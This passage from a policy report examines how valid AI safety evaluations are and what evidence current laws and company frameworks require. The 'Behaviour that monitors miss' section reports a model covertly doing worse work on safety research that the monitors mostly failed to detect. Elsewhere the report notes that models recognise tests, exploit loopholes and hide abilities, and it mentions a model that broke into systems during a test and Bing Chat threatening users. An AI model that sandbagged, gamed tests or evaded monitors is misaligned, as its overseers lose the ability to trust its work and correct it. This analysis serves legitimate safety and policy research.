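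### Trials in cybersecurity

Researchers have started similar experiments in cybersecurity. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial with 40 penetration testers, people who break into systems to find weaknesses. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly gave one tester in each pair an AI coding assistant. Testers could pursue different lines of attack, and the researchers scored each reported weakness by severity. The task is closer to real work than a puzzle with one answer, but the trial measures how much the assistant helps professionals, while a safety evaluation may be more concerned with novices.

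*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment on repairing security flaws. Each participant repairs two programs with an LLM and two without, and has 30 minutes for each program. Participants can run one set of tests as often as they like, but a hidden set runs only after they submit the repair. The hidden tests are meant to expose repairs that pass the visible tests without fixing the flaw, so they act as a reference standard for the visible tests. Designers of coding benchmarks could copy this kind of level 2 check, which takes little extra work.

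Neither design relates a model's score on standard hacking tasks to the help it gives an attacker.

### Behaviour that monitors miss

Bengio and colleagues report that models recognise tests and increasingly exploit loopholes in them, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Most evidence on the accuracy of behaviour tests comes from audits of models with planted flaws.

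Finding a flaw that nobody planted is therefore especially valuable. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour.

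In diagnostic terms, the monitors had low sensitivity for this target condition. OpenAI could discover this because it also compared matched tasks, which gave it evidence that did not depend on the monitors. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of work. A developer that had checked its monitors only on that model would have had no cases of this kind to test them on, and could have mistaken the absence of alerts for accuracy. The result does not establish how well the monitors detect other misbehaviour.

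### Safeguards that nobody complained about

Safeguard tests usually measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests that evaluators have written. A level 2 study would compare these refusal rates with how often people who keep trying for days or weeks get the help they want.

Zhang and colleagues come closest. They report that 89.6% of the novices with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. But this figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and somebody who did not mention a difficulty may never have asked for anything the model would refuse. The study gives good reason to doubt the safeguards of mid-2025, but it doesn't show which safeguard tests are accurate, because it didn't compare the models' refusal rates in standard tests with participants' experiences. Active Site's trial doesn't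 provide this evidence either, because its participants used models without safety classifiers.

### Gaps that reviewers have named

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave the public unprotected. They also note that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Without such data, nobody can establish whether an evaluation has reduced this harm.

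According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI trials also lack common standards and even a shared meaning of "uplift". Some organisations use the word for any improvement in human performance, others only for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model. Checklists for medical trials are designed for treatments that stay the same throughout, but a developer may update a model halfway through a study.

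The document contains 33 guidelines, including keeping to one version of a model and checking whether the control group secretly uses AI. Active Site's trial was good by these standards but not perfect, because two new models became available to participants before it ended and four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. The guidelines also set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the LLM group did better at cell culture with a p-value of 0.025, which meets the usual threshold but not this stricter one.

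The table gives one piece of evidence for each type of evaluation at each level. Developers may have unpublished evidence for the entries marked "none found".

| Level | Capability benchmarks | Biology tests | Cyber tests | Behaviour tests | Safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers did statistical testing | One virology test scored refusals as zero | None found | LLM judge agreed with experts in 83% of cases | None found |
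| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Medical chatbots scored 95% alone, their users 34% | Large uplift on a computer, no clear uplift in a laboratory | None found | Monitors mostly missed covert underperformance | None found |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Superforecasters would raise an estimate from 8% to 18% after a hypothetical result | Median outbreak forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the Active Site trial | None found | None found | None found |
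| 4. Therapeutic | None found | Sonnet 3.7's results contributed to stronger safeguards for the next model | OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | None found |
| 5. Public outcome | None found | None found | A break-in during a test, but no measured benefit | None found | None found |
| 6. Societal | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

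## What evidence do AI rules and safety frameworks ask for?

None of the main AI laws and company safety frameworks requires anyone to show that evaluations make the public safer, so the shortage of evidence at levels 5 and 6 doesn't violate them. European rules require the most of the tests themselves, because developers who follow them have to support the validity of their evaluations (levels 1 and 2). Several frameworks also connect evaluations to decisions (level 4) by stating what a developer will do after a bad result, but these commitments aren't evidence that results change decisions in practice.

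Many of the legal duties require developers to publish information about their tests, so a developer can comply with a weak test if it describes the test honestly. Suppose one developer runs an uplift trial with hundreds of novices, and another gives its model 20 multiple-choice questions. If the law requires only a summary of how they assessed the risk, both can comply by publishing one. A standard of evidence would also require them to show that their tests can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

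### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are risks from the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. The article sets no threshold or minimum accuracy, and "state of the art" is a relative standard, so a poor test may meet it if nobody has a better one.

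The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. The Code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it or a recognised European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand access to models or recall them were due to start in August 2026.

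Evaluations under the Code need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the model under the test conditions, and not caused by a software bug or by the model having seen the answers in training. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means another team could repeat the evaluation and get the same result. METR's (2025) example framework, which builds on the Code, adds state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, open-ended testing for surprises, and safety margins.

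This is the most explicit demand for level 2 evidence in any of these laws and frameworks. But developers don't have to compare an evaluation with a reference standard or report its error rates, and they could support external validity with little more than expert opinion. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with both benchmarks and uplift trials.

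The Code also requires developers to write their own if-then rule. They must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. After release, they must keep monitoring the model and use what they learn to revise their estimates of each risk's likelihood and severity. This monitoring could produce evidence about actual harm, but the Code doesn't require anyone to work out how much harm the evaluation prevented.

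Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply. Developers can show similarity partly through comparable benchmark scores. They can therefore rely partly on a benchmark of uncertain accuracy to skip the outside testing that might have exposed its errors.

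### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have all four duties.

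The framework must cover how the developer sets capability thresholds, tests for them and applies safeguards, but the law leaves the thresholds and the quality of the tests to the developer. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The requirement to implement it gives the law some force at level 4. For example, if a developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that scores above 65% on a test, releasing such a model without them could break the law. The law adds very little when the developer has promised only to consider all relevant evidence, so company lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

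Developers can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its legal duties in California and Europe. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own practices, including those that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with California's SB 53. A commitment made only in a voluntary document may be harder for the state to enforce.

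New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have set a legal standard for the release decision itself, by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law closely follows California's. One difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so the department might be able to raise the standard of evidence without a new law.

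### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote in February, sets an ambitious standard but few fixed consequences. One of its four capability thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. The developer of a model past that threshold should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is a level 5 claim because it concerns effects on the public. No trial could test it directly, so a developer would have to rely on linked evidence, and the policy doesn't specify which tests to use or how accurate they must be.

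This standard is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for this threshold, but says it cannot commit to following all the standard's recommendations on its own. It does commit to keeping protections at least as strong as those it gave Claude Opus 4. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors who will have one can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, and says it may pause in other circumstances too.

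The threshold for automated AI research has been hard to define. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice its usual speed and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed equals an 81-fold increase. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors slow it down by as much. Changing the definition twice in four months may be reasonable in a new field, but it makes it hard to study how accurate any test for the threshold is.

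Before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the earlier version of this threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In November 2026 the company announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

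Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that sets out its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The report must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is a level 6 question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the assessment is adequate.

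Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request this review. A separate outside review, about once a year, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy illustrates the difference between the two. It found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, which probably did no harm, and that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which could have produced false negatives.

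The policy also requires a public list of safety goals, and one of them led Anthropic to check a safeguard test against an independent method. Anthropic pays outsiders bounties to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for the same job, which the company compared with its bounty programmes between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the outsiders' combined findings, and Anthropic judged that it had met this goal.

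That comparison shows which method found more weaknesses, but not how many both missed. The overlap between their findings could be used to estimate that number. If the automated system found 40 weaknesses, the outsiders found 30, and 20 were the same, a capture-recapture estimate would put the total at 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they would have found 50, leaving about ten undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if both methods tended to find the same easy weaknesses.

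### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a more explicit if-then rule. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI is not to deploy it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, the same standard applies during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. People outside the company cannot calculate whether a risk has been sufficiently minimized.

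Under the framework, OpenAI screens models with automated evaluations and checks the results with "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies. Deep dives are the framework's closest equivalent to a reference standard. If OpenAI runs them mainly on models that the automated tests flag, they will expose false alarms but not dangers that the tests missed.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, saying that most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this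 is not yet a firm standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. In it, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. Evaluators set an alert threshold below each level to give warning before a model reaches it. Once a model reaches a level, DeepMind prepares a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before external release. The framework provides for updating safety cases after release, but developers can do that without measuring whether harm fell. Reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case found that outsiders can have trouble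 telling whether a particular case informed a decision.

| Instrument | What developers must measure | Must they show the test is valid? | What a bad result triggers | Must anyone check that harm fell? | Highest level with an evidence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks | Indirectly, through "state of the art" methods | Mitigation, with no set threshold | No, but incident reports are due | 2 |
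| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | Yes, but without error rates | No release until the developer finds the risk acceptable | No, but monitoring is due | 2 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own method | No | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No, but incident reports are due | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | No | Much as in California | No, but incident reports are due | None |
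| Anthropic's policy | Capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and remaining risk | No fixed test, but a "strong argument" | Stronger safeguards, and delay in some situations | No, though reports discuss how well safeguards work | Arguments about 5 and 6, with no set evidence |
| OpenAI's framework | High and Critical capabilities, and safeguards | Partly, through deep dives | No deployment until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | No | 2 |
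| Google DeepMind's framework | Distance from critical capability levels | No set standard | Safety case before release | No, though safety cases are updated | Arguments about 5, with no set evidence |

### What an if-then rule establishes

A developer that follows an if-then rule makes its decisions depend on test results. This satisfies the definition of level 4 without any research and makes the developer's later account easier to check, but it doesn't show that the decisions are better. Suppose a developer has 20 models, two of them dangerous, and adds safeguards to every model that scores above a threshold. If the test is no better than a coin toss, it will flag about one dangerous model and nine harmless ones. The results will have changed how the developer treats about half the models, but choosing those models at random would have worked just as well.

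Even if a test is accurate, the threshold for requiring a safeguard may be in the wrong place, given the harm the safeguard could prevent and the burden of imposing it. The safeguard may also fail, in which case the rule changes the decision without changing what happens to the public. Requirements to test safeguards partly address this problem, although a patient attacker may still get past a filter that testers could not.

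An if-then rule also depends on somebody recognising when it applies. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke in because, Constantin reports, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required closer monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Applying a safeguard to a whole class of models takes more resources than applying it only after a bad result, but it protects against some false negatives.

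### What incident reports could add

Incident reports are the most likely source of level 5 data under these laws. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. In Europe, developers report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

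Researchers could use incident reports to find evaluations that failed. If a model contributes to a cyberattack after its developer judged it incapable of doing so, the evaluation probably produced a false negative. The reports are much less useful for finding false alarms. A harmless model delayed for three months causes no incident, and neither does a dangerous model rightly withheld. Regulators who looked only at incidents would therefore see many reasons to make tests more cautious and few to make them less so.

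Counts of incidents are also hard to compare. A developer with ten reports may have worse safeguards than one with two, or it may have more users and look harder for problems. California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers events such as deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not everyday fraud. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated summaries of the reports each year. This protects companies' secrets, but it will stop outside researchers from matching an incident to the evaluation that missed it. Officials who hold the original reports could match them, but the law doesn't require it.

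### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often had limited access to the models they test. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), based on a survey of companies, shows that the terms varied from company to company. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported giving outsiders access to a model without safety training or filters. Another company let evaluators publish independently, subject to company review or possible redaction.

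Two American developers went further in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators across the industry, and notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps.

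In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Assessors work on site within an agreed scope and can talk to employees. The protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

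With this kind of access, an embedded evaluator could gather evidence that public reports can't provide. They could rerun a test to see whether the score is stable, or look for dangerous behaviour in records that the company's monitors had cleared. They could also see what managers planned before the results came in and what they did afterwards, the evidence most often missing at levels 3 and 4. Neither company has committed to having evaluators collect such evidence for every release.

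Redactions limit how much of this evidence the public can use, as they did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Some secrecy is justified, but it means readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement. Evaluators who depend on a company for access also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial stake in the company and to have incentives to be candid.

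### Why legislators and developers did not ask for more

California's legislators had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 puts into law. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and based on transparency. Newsom presented it as a balanced model for other states in the absence of a federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In New York, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Supporters of the bill saw the influence of powerful AI companies in the changes to it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators strengthened the governor's first proposal.

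Legislators have good reason to start by requiring publication. They can't sensibly require a sensitivity of 90% when nobody has a reference standard to measure it against, and published methods let researchers criticise weak tests. But publication works only if somebody can tell when a company has left something out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

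Anthropic's reasons are partly scientific. In 2024, it stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and its most accurate tests changed often. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval left its staff too little time to improve their methods. These are sensible reasons to leave particular benchmarks out of a policy, but they don't explain why there is no requirement to report how accurate the current tests are. Such a requirement could stay in force while the tests changed.

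The other main reason is competition. It led Anthropic to withdraw both its commitment to pause and its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. DeepMind's framework presents some safeguards as recommendations to the industry, because they would achieve little unless other developers adopted them too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

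In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to agree on safeguards now, even if they are imperfect, and strengthen them with experience. That is reasonable if somebody records the experience in a usable form, but under current rules, governments will learn much more about which procedures developers followed than about whether those procedures prevented harm.

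## How much evidence should deployment and policy decisions need?

Current rules seldom require evidence above level 2, and some people think governments should have waited for more evidence before making binding rules. In this debate, "evidence" can mean evidence that AI is dangerous or evidence that a test or rule would reduce the danger. For example, a government could have strong evidence that criminals use AI but no evidence that its evaluations stop them.

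### Evidence before binding rules

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises calls to wait for evidence and quotes several people who made them. In a letter opposing California's SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz would rely on existing regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal".

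Different evidence would satisfy each of them. Evidence of mass casualties would come only after a disaster. An uplift trial could measure the marginal risk that concerns Casado, because its control group has internet access.

A good reason to wait is that early rules may be bad. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Laws written then could have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most serious dangers.

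Some critics of AI put the burden of proof on those who want to adopt it. *Regulating AI* (2026) finds that policy reports from US states largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption, and it asks what evidence of benefit justifies AI's spread. That is a fair question about a particular use, such as reading scans, and NICE already asks it. It is much harder to answer for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, most of them unstudied before release.

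People who want no rules can also demand more evidence, knowing it will take years to collect. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did this. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors of Bommasani's article had undisclosed affiliations with companies.

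*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence companies themselves offer, using 2,664 public comments on possible federal AI rules and other government requests for information. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. But the study is weak evidence that industry is acting in bad faith, because trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses, and a count of citations does not measure their quality.

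An argument for waiting can also be right even if the person making it has something to gain. It is more useful to ask whether people who demand evidence will say what would change their minds, and whether they support the rules needed to collect that evidence.

### Acting on imperfect tests

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence will always leave out some dangers. Companies have little reason to publish embarrassing findings. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to study.

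The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a spacecraft with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in 20. If a harm is severe and irreversible, a government that insists on level 5 evidence may not get it until the harm has happened.

This argument does not apply to every harm. Governments can observe fraud, change the rules and see whether fraud falls. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish severe but recoverable disasters from permanent ones, and warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway. For instance, a model's high score on virology questions is not evidence that an attacker could obtain materials or spread a disease.

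Weak tests can lead to burdensome restrictions on harmless models, and to a loss of trust when the predicted harm doesn't happen. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was inevitable. An imperfect test can still support a decision if somebody knows roughly how often it is wrong. Without that knowledge, officials can't tell whether a restriction mostly affects dangerous models or harmless ones, so people who want to act on imperfect tests have a particularly strong reason to measure their error rates.

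### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a way to regulate AI while the evidence is incomplete. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce information and usually cost less.

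They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, they counted nine of the 15 in the European Union and one in the United States. They argue that voluntary disclosure is not enough because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, since a written record could later help an opponent in court.

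Experts can disagree about what the same evidence means. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) found no established process for forming such consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, develop one modelled on the UN's climate panel, which reports uncertainty and dissent as well as agreement. Agreement on what counts as a dangerous test result would be valuable, but the climate panel publishes a full assessment only about every five years, and Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding.

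Process rules can also substitute for action. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls it "dangerously naive" to start with transparency and add binding rules later if, as Amodei believes, powerful AI is only a year or two away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concludes that it is time to go beyond transparency. He mainly cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, rather than anything learned from reports that the new laws require.

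Legislators could make endless study less likely by setting a deadline. A law might require three years of incident reports and outside tests, specify which findings would trigger stricter rules, and make officials decide at the end with whatever evidence they have.

### Reassurance and warning

A developer can use an evaluation to reassure people that a model is safe or to warn them that it isn't. To judge a reassuring result, people need to know the test's sensitivity, because a test with low sensitivity misses many dangerous models. For a warning, they need to know its specificity, because a test with low specificity flags many harmless ones.

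Suppose 10% of models are dangerous. The table shows what evaluators can conclude when they know only one of the two figures precisely.

| What evaluators know about the test | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity is 95%, specificity is between 50% and 99% | 0.6–1.1% | 17–91% |
| Specificity is 99%, sensitivity is between 30% and 95% | 0.6–7.3% | 77–91% |

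A clean result is reassuring if the evaluation's sensitivity is known to be 95%, even if its specificity is very uncertain, but a bad result could then be strong evidence of a problem or almost none. When only the specificity is known, and it is 99%, a bad result is a serious warning, but a clean result may leave most of the original risk.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that its models now do well on most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Anthropic could argue that the risk was low when models did badly on such tests. It can no longer make that argument, but high scores aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

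The company responded by adding safeguards to its own model as a precaution, but found that the same uncertain results made a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to accept restrictions.

This asymmetry matters more when models can recognise tests. Such a model may hide an ability, which makes a clean result less reassuring, but an ability that appears in a test is still real. A developer that publishes a clean result should therefore report how many dangerous or deliberately flawed models the test has caught and missed. An official who wants to block a model should report how often the test flags harmless ones.

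### Seven decisions

Researchers have not agreed on how to make these decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes among its unresolved questions how developers should trade off competing aims when uncertainty is high. The table gives a suggested standard for each decision, based on whether it is reversible, which mistake would be worse, whether the action or its safeguards work, and how soon better evidence could arrive.

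| Decision | Reversible? | Costlier mistake | Does it work? | Better evidence | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Mostly | Missing a danger | Monitoring catches some misbehaviour | Within days | Level 1 for a small team, level 2 for wide access |
| Public release | Partly | Missing a danger | Safeguards stop some misuse | Within months | Level 2, with known sensitivity |
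| Downloadable weights | No | Missing a danger | Users can remove safeguards | After months of hosted use | Level 2 on modified versions, and some level 5 data |
| Adding safeguards | Yes | Usually missing a danger | Partly | Soon afterwards | Level 1 and a plausible warning |
| Removing safeguards | Yes, on hosted models | Missing a danger | It restores lost uses | After a limited trial | Level 2, with known sensitivity |
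| Legal threshold | Slowly | Depends on what it triggers | Better for reporting than for blocking | After a year or more | Level 1 for reporting, level 2 for blocking |
| Moratorium | Yes, but not the lost time | Disputed | Unknown | Possibly too late | Linked evidence up to levels 5 and 6 |

**Internal use.** A small team needs little more than stable test results to start using a model, because the team can stop at any time and will learn quickly from monitored use. Giving thousands of employees access requires tests that are known to detect sabotage and attempts to break into other systems. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a model kept inside a company can still cause harm outside it. OpenAI paused some training only after the break-in, but testing should lead to such decisions before harm occurs.

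**Public release.** A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but can't undo the harm already done. Requiring level 5 evidence before any release would make no sense, since effects on the public mostly appear afterwards. Developers can instead release a model to a limited group first and look for common harms before expanding access.

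Developers can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once people have downloaded them. Bengio and colleagues report fundamental limits to how well developers can safeguard models with downloadable weights. Evaluators should therefore try to remove these models' safeguards and test the resulting versions.

Suppose that tests leave a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model does $10 million of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after a month, the expected harm is $100,000. If people download it and use it for three years, the expected harm is $3.6 million. The chance of danger would have to be about 0.03% to bring that down to $100,000. A clean result could lower the chance from 10% to 0.03% only if the test had a sensitivity of about 99.75%. To establish that sensitivity, evaluators would need to test about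 1,200 dangerous models and miss none.

No test of AI models will have that kind of record soon. A developer could instead host a model for several months and release the weights only if monitoring finds little harm. Downloadable models let more researchers study advanced AI, so waiting delays some of that research. Waiting also achieves little if an equally capable model is already available to download.

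Weak evidence of a risk can justify a safeguard that imposes little burden, provided tests show that it blocks at least some misuse. Removing a safeguard requires better evidence, because the developer is relying on evidence that it isn't needed. A lack of incidents isn't enough, since the safeguard may have prevented them. An uplift trial with the safeguard turned off would be more informative, as would removing it for a randomly chosen group of low-risk customers. If developers add safeguards easily but rarely remove them, useless ones will accumulate. Giving each safeguard a review date would help.

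**Legal thresholds.** The computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but Casper and colleagues defend it for rules such as registration, where a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork. Even there, the threshold will need revision, because developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions. Blocking a release requires a test with known sensitivity and specificity, and a reason to think that another model would not cause the same harm anyway.

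Amodei's proposal combines the two kinds of threshold. Models above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing, and the government could block those that pose unacceptable risks. Medical screening often works this way, using a cheap test to select people for a more specific one before anyone has surgery. The proposal can work only as well as the outside tests, and their error rates are not yet known for most dangers.

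The dispute over a moratorium on developing more capable AI is mainly about future models and other countries, so test results for a current model cannot settle it. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Supporters of a moratorium would need linked evidence that continued development could plausibly lead to catastrophe and that enough countries would comply, but they can't reasonably be expected to test the outcome itself in a trial.

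Governments can prepare for a moratorium on much weaker evidence than they would need to impose one, because preparing costs far less. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, also distinguishes having the option to slow down from using it. Testing ways to verify what other countries are training would also provide some of the missing evidence on whether a moratorium could work.
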